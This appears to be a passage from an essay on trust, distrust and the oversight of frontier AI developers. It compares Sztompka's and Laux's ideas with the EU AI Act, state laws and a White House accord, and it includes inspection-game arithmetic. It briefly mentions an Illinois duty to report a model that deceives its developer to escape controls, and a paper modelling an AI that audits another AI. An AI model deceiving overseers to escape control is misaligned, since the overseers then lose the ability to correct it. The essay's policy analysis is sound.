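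The same trade-off arises when three examiners decide whether a model passes the capability test. If all three must agree on a pass, a developer with a 10% chance of corrupting each examiner has a 0.1% chance of obtaining a false pass, while a competitor with the same chance could block an honest pass 27% of the time. If two votes decide, each succeeds 2.8% of the time. Majority rule is therefore better unless a false pass is far worse than a false fail, as it may be for biological weapons. These figures hold only if the examiners are independent. Three examiners who work for one firm that needs the developer's business offer little more protection than one.

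Braithwaite calls his design a republican architecture of trust, which connects it with the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit. In *A republican dispersion of powers*, Pettit (2020) credits Braithwaite with deeply influencing his thinking about regulation and institutional design. In Pettit's republican theory, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree.

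This gives a reason for checks that Hardin's argument lacks. On Hardin's reasoning, a citizen who was certain of the developer's honesty would not need a second test. A republican could reply that the public's safety would still depend on the developer's goodwill, which the developer might withdraw. The reply is stronger against a government, which can imprison people, than against a company whose models expose them to a risk. It also does not show how much a check is worth. It applies to the regulator as well, since an official who could withdraw licences at will would have the kind of power that republicans fear. A regulator that moves up the pyramid should therefore have to give reasons that the developer can contest in court.

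### Sztompka's two paradoxes

Braithwaite's thesis needs an explanation of how built-in distrust makes anyone more trusting, and Sztompka's book offers one. In Freik's summary of the book, to trust people is to bet on what they will do when one can neither foresee nor control it. Before betting, one can look at the other person's reputation, performance and appearance, but people can manipulate all three. It is often safer to look at the other person's circumstances. Sztompka asks whether anyone can hold them accountable, and whether they have deliberately restricted their own options.

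Checks make trust a safer bet, because people who expect punishment are less likely to betray it. They also limit the loss if trust is betrayed, since the victim can go to court or vote the offender out. Like insurance, this protection makes people readier to take a risk. This is the mechanism behind Sztompka's first paradox, that democracy breeds a culture of trust by institutionalizing distrust.

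The book finds institutionalized distrust in ten principles of democracy, a later version of the list that Laux condensed for AI:

- the need for those in power to have legitimacy
- regular elections and limited terms of office
- separation of powers
- the rule of law and independent courts
- constitutionalism and judicial review
- due process
- civil rights
- law enforcement
- open debate
- principles of civic activity

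These principles guard against citizens as well as rulers. For example, law enforcement would be unnecessary if nobody expected citizens to break the law.

Voluntary restrictions can cast suspicion on people who decline them, which Sztompka illustrates with marriage. A couple who marry in church show that they are serious by making it harder to separate. But once this option exists, a partner who refuses it comes under suspicion, even if the refusal has nothing to do with commitment. Voluntary audits could have the same effect on AI developers. When some invite outside auditors, people will wonder what the others have to hide. This puts useful pressure on a developer that is hiding something, but it is unfair to a small company that cannot afford the audit. Requiring audits of all developers by law avoids this problem, though developers can then no longer show good faith by volunteering.

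Sztompka also says that a culture of trust tends to grow under consistent norms, a stable social order, transparency, a familiar environment and accountability. Audits and published results can make AI developers more transparent and accountable. They can do much less to provide stability and familiarity while AI systems and their uses change from month to month, so good checks may not be enough to make people feel secure.

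Sztompka's second paradox is that checks support trust best when they are kept as insurance and used sparingly, only after significant breaches. Freik describes two self-reinforcing patterns behind this. Where distrust prevails, controls are always active. Citizens conclude that nobody trusts them and that something must be wrong with the system, so they become more distrustful. Where trust prevails, the authorities intervene only occasionally, and each intervention shows that breaches are rare and are corrected.

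Taken literally, this is poor advice for testing AI models. If the regulator seldom reran the test, false reports would often go unnoticed, and the absence of scandals would be no evidence of honesty. But the regulator could check often without punishing often, much as a smoke alarm monitors the air all day but disturbs people only when it sounds. The regulator could retest every model by a routine that staff barely notice and keep investigations and fines for serious breaches. The harder case is a check that staff do notice, such as an inspector who questions engineers at their desks.

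It is also hard to tell which way the influence runs. Authorities are busiest where misconduct is common, and misconduct makes people distrustful whether or not the authorities respond. A country with active inspectors and suspicious citizens may have both because its companies cheated.

Sztompka tests the theory on Poland, where the evidence is mixed. Under communism, people distrusted almost everything official and readily believed news from private sources. Trust rose after communism fell but collapsed once the reforms disappointed people, even though democratic institutions were by then in place. It began to recover in the mid-1990s. Sztompka credits the new constitution and peaceful changes of government through elections, but also strong economic growth, the prospect of joining Western alliances, and a generation that had grown up under different conditions. The recovery fits the claim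 that checks create trust, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. The earlier collapse shows that new checks do not produce trust quickly or on their own.

A broader trend also seems to count against the theory. In the later article *Worrying about trust*, Sztompka notes that trust in rulers and their institutions has decayed even as democracy has spread across the world, and calls this a puzzle. One possible answer is that checks mainly help people trust each other, while also exposing what their rulers do wrong. Braithwaite's thesis would then still hold, because it concerns everyday dealings. But a government that audited developers in the hope of raising public confidence in AI would be disappointed.

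Sztompka finds that autocracies reverse the democratic pattern. Their rulers demand unconditional trust in themselves or in the system, and punish people who don't show it. They also keep their subjects under constant surveillance, so the trust goes only one way. According to Freik's summary, this produces pervasive distrust.

### Safeguards and distrustful citizens

Bertsou's distinction between liberal and citizen distrust counts against concluding from this that distrustful citizens are good for democracy. In her view, safeguards are meant to prevent a distrustful citizenry, and once they work, government needs citizens' trust to function. She compares political distrust to a machine that monitors a hospital patient. Accurate readings are good, but they are no comfort if the patient is dying.

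Defenders of distrust can reply that it is sometimes justified and useful. Minorities who face unjust laws have good reason to distrust the government, and their protests may bring about better laws. Bertsou finds this the most convincing argument for distrust and accepts that such distrust can correct a democracy. But she thinks it helps the political system only if citizens can replace the untrustworthy official or reform the institution. When one government after another seems untrustworthy, people lose faith in elections too.

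Like Bertsou, Braithwaite wants safeguards so that people can trust, so their arguments are compatible. The weak point in Bertsou's is the assumption that safeguards keep working once they are in place. An audit of AI models can become a formality within a few years if its readers accept every report without question. Some people, such as journalists and researchers, have to keep checking whether the auditors still do their job, even if most citizens don't have to.

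Recent writing on democracy suggests that neither trust nor distrust reliably protects institutions. Kołczyńska, in *Does political trust strengthen democracy?*, argues that increases in trust may sometimes favour democratic decline. Piotrowski, in *A Republic of distrust, fear and division*, a polemic about Poland, argues that a narrative of distrust brought the country's rulers at the time to power. Their government went on to weaken the independence of the courts. Citizens' distrust can thus help to destroy the checks that liberal distrust created. Whether trust or distrust does good depends on whether it fits the conduct of the people it concerns, and citizens need working checks to judge that conduct.

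### Whether law can replace trust

Some economists give trust a much smaller role than Braithwaite does. Simpson quotes Oliver Williamson, who reserved trust for relations between family, friends and lovers. On this view, people everywhere else pursue their own interests with guile, and contracts and incentives keep order. Law then substitutes for trust, and a legal system can sustain itself once it exists, whether or not citizens trust each other.

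Simpson argues that the rule of law and a culture of trust promote each other. In a culture of trust, people can reasonably presume that others will keep their commitments, rather than having to pick out the few who are honest, as in a neighbourhood where nobody needs to lock the door. He thinks this culture arises from a social norm that people should keep their commitments, which enough of them accept and are willing to enforce against those who break it. He doubts that the explanation is simply that some societies contain more virtuous people.

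Law would need such a norm because its checks depend on the people who carry them out. The second capability test protects the public only if an engineer hands over the right model, an examiner records the real score, and an official reads the report. A regulator can add a check on each of them, but other people then have to carry out those checks honestly. If everyone involved cheated whenever it was safe, no practical number of checks would be enough.

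Simpson's claim is about what people have reason to do, and he accepts that they may act differently. He also cites studies in which trust between people correlates with tax compliance, less corruption and obedience to COVID-19 restrictions. These correlations fit his view, but good government could equally cause the trust, or prosperity could cause both.

A follower of Hardin could object that the law needs people to be trustworthy, which is different from needing them to trust. An examiner who records the true score does her job properly even if she trusts nobody. This objection is good for a single examiner but weaker for a whole industry, because people are less willing to follow a norm when they think others ignore it. A developer that believes all its competitors falsify their results will be reluctant to report a fail and lose months of sales. Its honesty then depends partly on whether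 it trusts the others, and a second test that applies to everyone gives it grounds to do so.

If Simpson is right, those who make and enforce the law have to consider its effect on trust alongside their other aims, and these can conflict. Suppose a developer confesses that it submitted a false report two years ago. A fine would be fair to the competitors that reported truthfully and lost sales. But waiving the fine might encourage others to confess, and would preserve the frank relations that Braithwaite's regulator depends on at the base of the pyramid.

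## Distrust in proposals and laws for AI

Drafters of AI laws must decide, for each duty, whether to accept the developer's word or require someone else to check it. Braithwaite and Sztompka argued that checks can support trust, but neither was writing about software. In 2023, Laux turned their ideas into principles for the people who oversee AI systems, and three American advocacy and research groups published a harsher proposal in the same spirit. The European Union, three American states and the White House have since produced rules or pledges that differ considerably in how much they rely on the developer's word.

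### Two kinds of overseer

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required "effective" human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit and policing. It gave little guidance on what would make oversight effective. Laux first distinguishes overseers by whether they can change the original decision. A first-degree overseer can, as when a moderator at Meta decides whether to remove a post that software has flagged. A second-degree overseer, such as an appeal panel, can only correct the decision afterwards.

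Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had taken down.

Some systems leave no room for a first-degree overseer in daily use. If a bank's software blocks every card payment whose fraud score passes a threshold, nobody judges the individual payment. Only the developers who set the threshold influenced the outcome beforehand. Laux would therefore give developers some of the duty of oversight, since a user might otherwise satisfy the law just by having a stop button within reach. This would be decided case by case, and would apply especially to systems that keep changing after they are sold.

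In the running example, the manager who decides that a test score is good enough for release is a first-degree overseer, and an outside body that reruns the test after release is a second-degree one. If the law forbids release until that body approves it, the body becomes a first-degree overseer too. It can then prevent harm instead of discovering it afterward, but the time it takes delays the product.

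A rule that depends only on whether a human took part in a decision is easy to evade. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions without their consent. Laux cites the worry that a company can escape this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A self-interested company would do this, since it costs less than employing a reviewer with the time and authority to disagree. The AI Act's article on oversight avoids the loophole because it applies no matter how small the human's role is, though only to high-risk systems.

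Laux distinguishes four problems, since either kind of overseer can lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and the remedies differ. An auditor who cannot find bias in a hospital's treatment recommendations would benefit from statistical training and may not need a full medical education. Such training would not correct the incentives of an auditor who wants the hospital's next contract.

Overseers' competence may be the harder problem. Organisations usually install an AI system because it outperforms people at some task, and then ask people to catch its mistakes. Laux cites some researchers who think people cannot do this even with more training, and experiments on overseers give that view some support. Letting people override a system also does not always make it safer. Airbus tried to prevent human error by designing aircraft whose flight system can overrule the pilot, while Boeing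 let pilots overrule the automation. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not intervene where doing so would increase the risk.

### Six principles and a conflict between them

The table gives the effect that Laux expects each of the six principles to have on the two failings.

| Principle | What it asks for | Effect on wrong incentives | Effect on lack of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
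| Justification | Evidence that the overseers can do the job | Helps | Helps |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors who rotate | Helps, for second-degree overseers | May do harm |
| Collective decisions | More than one overseer per decision | Helps | May help |
| Limited competence of institutions | Overseers with a bounded remit, who check each other | Helps, for second-degree overseers | May help |
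| Justiciability and accountability | Courts, appeals and liability | Helps | Helps |
| Transparency | Public information about the oversight itself | Helps | Helps |

On justification, Laux takes up a proposal by the researcher Ben Green that a public agency should write a report defending its use of an AI system, with experimental evidence that the planned human oversight works. A regulator could apply the idea to outside testers of frontier models, for example by giving them ten models, some of which engineers have secretly trained to perform a dangerous task, and counting how many of those the testers identify. Laux thinks such benchmarks are easier to agree on for safety than for fairness, because people agree that injuries are bad but disagree about which decisions are fair.

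Accountability may extend to the overseers. Doctors already face malpractice claims, and Laux suggests considering similar claims against other overseers who fail through negligence or intent. An auditor who might have to pay damages for wrongly passing a system has a motive to examine it more carefully, which partly offsets the wish to keep the client. Victims could bring such claims only if they knew how the oversight worked, so accountability depends on transparency.

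Laux wants overseers to disclose information mostly about themselves. The public should know whether a human is really involved, because companies gain from pretending that one is, and whether the overseers rely on AI in their own work. Laux would also publish the results of experiments on how well overseers perform.

The principles of rotation and justification conflict because rotation can prevent auditors from acquiring the skill that justification requires. Laux proposes combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

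Rotating auditors is sensible, but it does not address the shortage of people who can do the work. If only three firms can test for weapons knowledge, a developer that changes auditors every four years will return to its first one after twelve years, and all three firms know this. American law on company accounts compromises by requiring the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years but letting the firm stay. The firm keeps its knowledge of the client, but it still has a financial interest in the fee.

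Laux writes mainly about public bodies and says only that the principles may also apply to private companies. The article offers no way to decide how much a given check is worth, so a legislator would still need something like the cost comparison that follows from Hardin's premises.

### Zero trust

In computer security, "zero trust" means checking every user and device on a network, including those already inside it. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) applies the same approach to AI companies. A month earlier, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and others had agreed to voluntary safety commitments, including letting independent security experts test their systems. The three advocacy groups thought these commitments were inadequate. According to CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public*, Ben Winters, who co-wrote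 the framework, said it aimed to reverse the premise that companies can regulate themselves.

The framework has three principles:

1. Government should start at once by enforcing the laws it already has, such as those on discrimination, consumer protection and competition.
2. New rules should draw bright lines that are easy to administer.
3. At every stage of a system's life, the company should have to prove that the system is not harmful.

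The preference for bright-line rules comes from distrust of auditors as well as of companies. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC argue that complex schemes built on auditing look robust but in practice strengthen the largest companies, burden small ones and hamper regulators. The groups are especially wary of audits by a company's own staff or by vendors it hires. A ban takes less judgment to enforce. An inspector can see whether a company sells software that infers employees' emotions, but needs expertise and inside information to tell whether a risk assessment was thorough.

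The groups therefore want to prohibit emotion recognition, predictive policing, remote biometric identification, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing. They would also bar the dominant cloud providers from owning large commercial AI businesses. This ownership ban goes further than anything in Laux because it would remove a conflict of interest rather than monitor the people who have it.

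The third principle changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the capability test gives an ambiguous score. The developer can release the model if the regulator has to prove danger, but not if the developer has to prove safety. The groups compare this with the approval of medicines, where roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market. The comparison shows the drawback as well as the benefit, because requiring developers to prove safety turns every inconclusive result into a delay. The earlier arithmetic about false alarms therefore matters even more here. The delay may be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for a system that recommends films.

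Winters said the coalition was not endorsing a new regulator. This is a weak point, because somebody has to judge the company's proof. The framework itself refers to approval, and to regulators who may order further tests beforehand. It also calls for annual audits after release by independent third parties with full access to the system and its data. The framework therefore depends on competent and honest overseers, which is the problem Laux started from.

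Their demands have fared better in Europe than at home. The final AI Act bans social scoring. It also bans emotion recognition, predictive policing and remote biometric identification in certain settings, with exceptions. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). None of the American rules below puts the burden of proof on developers before release or restricts who may own an AI business.

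### The rules compared

The next table compares Laux's principles with rules that are now in force, enacted or agreed. It splits accountability into penalties and complaints, and puts the choice of checker under limited competence, because a developer that picks its own examiner has power over both sides of the examination. California and New York share a column because Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that they use the same core template.

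| Principle | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | California and New York | Illinois | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification: what the developer must show | That the system meets the Act's requirements before sale | How it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk | The same, with a yearly audit of compliance | That its controls work, to an auditor and its own board |
| Periodical mandates | Certificates expire after four or five years; no rotation of auditors | None | Yearly audits; no rotation of auditors | None |
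| Collective decisions | Two people confirm a biometric identification, with exceptions | None | None; a lead auditor signs | A board committee reviews compliance |
| Limited competence: who picks and pays the checker | The provider, which usually checks itself | No outside checker | The developer, within limits | The developer |
| Accountability: highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is more | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None |
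| Accountability: who can complain | Anyone, to a national authority | The state can sue; in California anyone can report an incident | Anyone can report an incident; only the attorney general can sue | No formal route |
| Transparency: what the developer must publish | An entry in an EU database | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same, with a redacted audit report | A roadmap for safety controls |

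The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act kept the 2021 proposal's duty of human oversight and required users of high-risk systems to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also gave anyone who suspects a breach the right to complain to a national authority, which critics had said the proposal lacked.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, including recruitment and credit, so a recruitment system may reach the market without outside certification. Such certification is required mainly for biometrics and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed it. Even then, the provider can usually choose the certifying body.

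The Act sets separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a developer to withdraw the model. Of all these rules, the power to evaluate models is the closest to the second capability test in the running example. Unlike that test, the Commission's evaluations are not routine, and a regulator that needs a reason to look will mostly look where something has already gone wrong.

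The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can fine their developers from August 2026. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028.

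California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing which risks they test for and what they will do about them. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a summary by The Paypers.

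Under these laws, as under parts of the EU's, developers generally assess their own risks and disclose the results, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The laws rely on the company's word but make lying risky. Journalists and staff can compare a company's published framework with what it does, and California protects employees who report dangers. But if nobody inside the company speaks up, outsiders can't tell a false summary from a true one.

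The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds an outside check on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no comparable requirement.

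Several clauses read as if their drafters had a knave in mind:

- Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
- The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.
- Staff who deal with safety incidents must have an anonymous channel for warnings. Officers and directors see the warnings every quarter, except any director or officer whom the warning accuses.
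- A developer must report when a model deceives it to escape its controls outside a test, in a way that raises catastrophic risk, so the drafters did not take the AI system's good behaviour for granted either.

Other clauses leave the developer a good deal of control. It chooses the auditor and can choose the same one every year, so the auditor still has a reason to please it. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC could fairly say that they warned against such contracted vendors. The developer also redacts the report before publishing it, to protect trade secrets, security or other interests. It has to describe and justify its redactions, but the copy it must send to the state is also redacted, so a suspicious attorney general would need another way to learn what was removed.

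On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

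As written, the Accord is designed around distrust, since each of its four layers exists in case the one below it fails. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements, so a company that skipped all four layers would break a promise to the president without breaking any law.

In December the companies accepted deadlines. By December 31 each is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. No deadline requires the auditors to finish anything, so a company could meet them all without a completed audit.

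It also matters who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and sees a giant loophole in the deal. The question is a good one, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements. The Illinois act at least requires auditors to be competent, including having experience working with experts in frontier safety, but it creates no body to approve them in advance.

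### What would happen to a false pass

The developer in the running example reports that its model passed the capability test when it failed. In California or New York, the lie would appear in a published summary. It would be illegal, but an outsider would have no way to detect it, so exposing it would depend on the engineer who saw the failed runs.

An Illinois auditor would have access to internal records, so a competent one would have a better chance of noticing that the logs do not match the summary. But the audit covers compliance with the act's requirements, which include following the framework that the developer wrote. The act does not require the auditor to rerun the test. If the framework prescribes a test so easy that any model would pass, the developer can follow it and get a clean report. The act therefore protects the public better against a developer that lies about its results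 than against one that chooses easy tests.

An auditor under the Accord might find either problem, since the audit assesses whether the controls work. The auditor would report it to the board committee, but the company is not obliged to tell anyone else.

Deterrence depends on the size of the penalty as well as the chance of discovery. A company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the highest fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. A false pass brings the developer months of sales. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out, the fine alone would not make honesty more profitable. The fine does not increase with revenue, so it would deter a company with revenue of $20 billion even less.

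The EU's maximum fine grows with a developer's revenue. Once it exceeds the €15 million minimum, it is 3% of annual revenue, or about eleven days' worth, which is still less than months of sales. But the Commission can also take a model off the market, and a developer that loses the sales has gained nothing by lying. Illinois gives its officials no such power over a model that fails. The American states have built only the lower half of what Braithwaite calls a regulatory pyramid, in which sanctions become more severe toward the top.

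These comparisons leave out some consequences of being caught. A developer that lied about a weapons test could lose customers and staff and face claims under other laws, which the Illinois act expressly leaves in place. But the act itself gives private people no right to sue. The state must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, which is an odd priority if the worry is that developers will stay silent.

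Illinois comes closest to presuming that a company and its checker will each act in their own interest when dealing with each other. The EU presumes self-interest in its powers over general-purpose models, but not in its treatment of most high-risk systems. California and New York rely on companies' own statements and punish false ones. The Accord relies on the company's word at every layer, including on whether it will hire a checker.

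### The case for lighter rules

Some arguments for lighter rules do not depend on trusting anyone's character. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote in a post quoted by CGTN that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". He believes the country must remove bureaucratic obstacles to win the AI race. On this view, a slow or clumsy rule costs money and may also give the lead to a rival state whose developers nobody in America can audit.

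Concern that vetting advanced AI models could weaken America's technological edge has already shaped policy. It led Trump to postpone signing an order on vetting in May 2026, Newsday (2026) reports. A draft had given the government 90 days to examine a model before release. The version Trump signed in June allows 30 days and makes participation voluntary for developers, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

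Sacks's argument is strong against long reviews before release. Leading models now replace one another within months, so a 90-day wait could use up much of a model's time as a leading model. His argument is much weaker against the state laws, which let developers release a model without prior approval. For a company with over $500 million in revenue, publishing a framework and paying for an annual audit is a small expense.

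Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, offered a different reason for confidence at the signing of the Accord: "Safety is how trust is earned." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this the day's credo. On this view, companies that want customers have a commercial reason to be safe, so the state does not need to supply one. This kind of trust rests on what Hardin calls encapsulated interest, and it covers only the failures that customers would notice.

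Lawyers for companies raise a more practical complaint. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. A developer that has to satisfy fifty legislatures may spend its safety staff's time on paperwork. So far, though, the laws are fairly similar. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two states.

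The Illinois General Assembly also allowed developers to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules if the state finds it equivalent and it requires comparable independent audits. A voluntary pledge like the Accord is very unlikely to qualify. A discussion draft in Congress, the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a subtitle on independent verification and whistleblowers, and might qualify if it became law.

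Perhaps the best argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI testers don't yet have the kind of standards that accountants have built up over generations. If a legislature wrote a detailed test into law today, developers might have to keep running it long after it had stopped measuring anything useful. The signatories of the Accord have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and their engineers know more about the subject than any legislature does.

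But companies that write the standards also decide what their auditors will look for. Hadfield and Clark's objection about the democratic deficit applies here, and publishing the standards would partly answer it. The administration's June order moves in the opposite direction. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks Trump to publish the government's framework for reviewing frontier models, and objects to a confidential process. The public has to take both the companies' standards and the government's on trust if it can see neither.

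*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has praised working with AI companies in preference to regulating them. Braithwaite would recognise this as the base of his regulatory pyramid and might approve of starting there. Persuasion works at the base because the company knows what comes next if it fails. The Accord mentions only that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and the government has not announced what it will do if a signatory has no auditor on January 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

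## Game models of inspection

A fine deters a developer only if someone is likely to catch the violation, and an inspector has a reason to inspect only if there are violations to catch. Game theorists study this dependence with the inspection game. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare evasion among the game's applications.

In the running example, suppose the developer's model has failed the capability test. The developer can report the failure or falsely report a pass. It gains b from a false report, but loses F if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses k if it reruns the test, and gains v if it catches a false report. Each side chooses without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the payoffs when b = 10, F = 50, k = 2 and v = 20.

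| | Inspector reruns the test | Inspector does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports falsely | Developer −40, inspector 18 | Developer 10, inspector 0 |
| Developer reports truthfully | Developer 0, inspector −2 | Developer 0, inspector 0 |

No cell of the table is stable. If the inspector always reruns the test, the developer reports truthfully, and the inspector is wasting money. If the inspector then stops, the developer starts to cheat, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is one in which both act at random. Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two options:

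- The developer is indifferent when its gain equals its expected loss, so b = (inspection rate) × F. The inspection rate is b/F = 10/50, or 20%.
- The inspector is indifferent when its cost equals its expected gain, so k = (violation rate) × v. The violation rate is k/v = 2/20, or 10%.

The fine appears only in the first equation, so if the legislature doubles F to 100, the inspection rate halves to 10% and the violation rate stays at 10%. The inspector responds to the heavier fine by inspecting less, until cheating is exactly as attractive as before. Undetected false reports rise from 8% of all reports to 9%. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about police and criminals in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), which modelled crime as a game between the two. Two more elaborate models in his *Penalty and Crime* (1993) also showed that penalties change what the police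 do but not the amount of crime.

Critics doubt that the players' payoffs are this separate. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading because one player's payoffs depend on the other's. For example, if a tax office keeps the fines it collects, a heavier fine also raises the inspector's gain. If that gain, v, doubles along with the fine, F, violations fall by half. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises the game using studies done mainly in Britain and finds that severity may affect offending after all, though less reliably than incentives for obeying the law.

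Even if Tsebelis is only roughly right, the inspector's own incentives deserve as much attention as the fine. Halving the cost of the test would halve violations, and so would doubling what the inspector gains from a catch. Raising the inspector's costs would increase violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same game between an AI system that solves problems and another that audits its answers, where the auditor is also penalized for challenging a correct answer. A human inspector might face a similar penalty when a powerful company complains about a fruitless inspection. If each fruitless inspection costs the inspector an extra 5, the violation rate rises from 10% to 28%.

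The game also assumes that every developer cheats whenever it benefits from cheating. Suppose instead that 95% of developers are honest by character. At most 5% of reports can be false, which is below the 10% at which the inspector gains from inspecting, so the inspector never inspects and the dishonest 5% cheat freely. The earlier cost formula favoured a second test at the same level of honesty because it counted a loss to society of 1000, but an inspector who stands to gain only 20 doesn't have that reason to run the test.

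### Committing to a rate in advance

If a law requires the inspector to rerun the test for a random 21% of reports, and developers know this, a false report would gain 10 and lose 10.5 on average, so the developer reports truthfully. Von Stengel extends a result by the mathematician Michael Maschler, who found that an inspector can commit to essentially the same inspection rate as in the mixed equilibrium and get full compliance while inspections last. The inspector gains from this commitment, and the developer does as well as before.

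This holds only if the inspector prefers honest reports to false ones. An inspector paid only in bounties would not, because it earns nothing from honest developers. So let v be the harm from a false report, which does 20 in damage unless the inspector catches it. Without commitment, the inspector's expected loss is 2 per report. If the inspector commits to inspecting about 20% of reports, there is no damage, and its only loss is the cost of the inspections, about 0.4 per report.

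Commitment also makes the fine effective again. If F doubles, the inspector can commit to half as many inspections and still deter every false report.

Keeping the commitment to inspect is the hard part, because once every developer is honest, every inspection comes back clean, and an official looking for savings will be tempted to skip some. A statute can remove that temptation by requiring the inspections. Illinois's yearly audit is such a commitment, although the auditor need not rerun the test. The European Commission, by contrast, can decide case by case whether to evaluate a model.

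A fixed budget also weakens the commitment. Suppose the regulator can afford one inspection for every two releases, and the developer can see when the regulator has used it. By von Stengel's formula, the regulator should inspect the first release with probability one in six. The developer then reports the first result truthfully, but cheats on the second whenever the regulator has already used its inspection. The regulator can avoid this by drawing lots separately for each release, provided it has the money to inspect several in a row.

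### Inspections that miss violations

So far every inspection has caught every false report. If an inspection catches only a share d of them, the equilibrium inspection rate becomes b/(dF) and the violation rate k/(dv). Both get worse as d falls:

| Share of false reports that an inspection catches | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | 33% | 17% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% |

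The last row matches the compliant auditor from the earlier calculations. In that case, the regulator has to inspect every report just to make cheating break even. If the auditor caught cheating any less often, the developer would cheat every time.

When the inspector has discretion, better tests therefore reduce violations more than heavier fines do, since doubling the detection probability d halves violations and doubling the fine F does not. When the inspector has committed to an inspection rate, better tests and heavier fines deter equally well, because the developer cares only about its expected loss.

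*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also prioritizes detection. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of spotting a deficiency in any control it checks. The chance of finding a given deficiency is therefore 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. The book recommends automating checks and focusing them on the riskiest controls. The three-year figure is not very reassuring for frontier models, because it assumes that the deficiency is still there at the third audit, whereas a developer that cheats on a capability test may have replaced the model before the second.

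### Fines smaller than the gain

All of this requires the fine, F, to be larger than the gain from a false report, b. If the gain is larger, as it would be under the Illinois act, b/F is greater than one and no inspection rate is high enough to deter the developer.

New York's law on frontier developers probably has the same problem. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a false pass lets a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the law's threshold, release a model a month early. If a quarter of that month's revenue is extra profit, the developer gains about $10 million. Even if it were certain to be caught and fined $1 million for a first violation, it would still come out about $9 million ahead. To deter this developer with fines alone, the state would need a penalty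 above $10 million if it caught every false report, above $50 million if it caught one in five, and above $83 million if it inspected one in five reports with a test that catches 60% of false ones.

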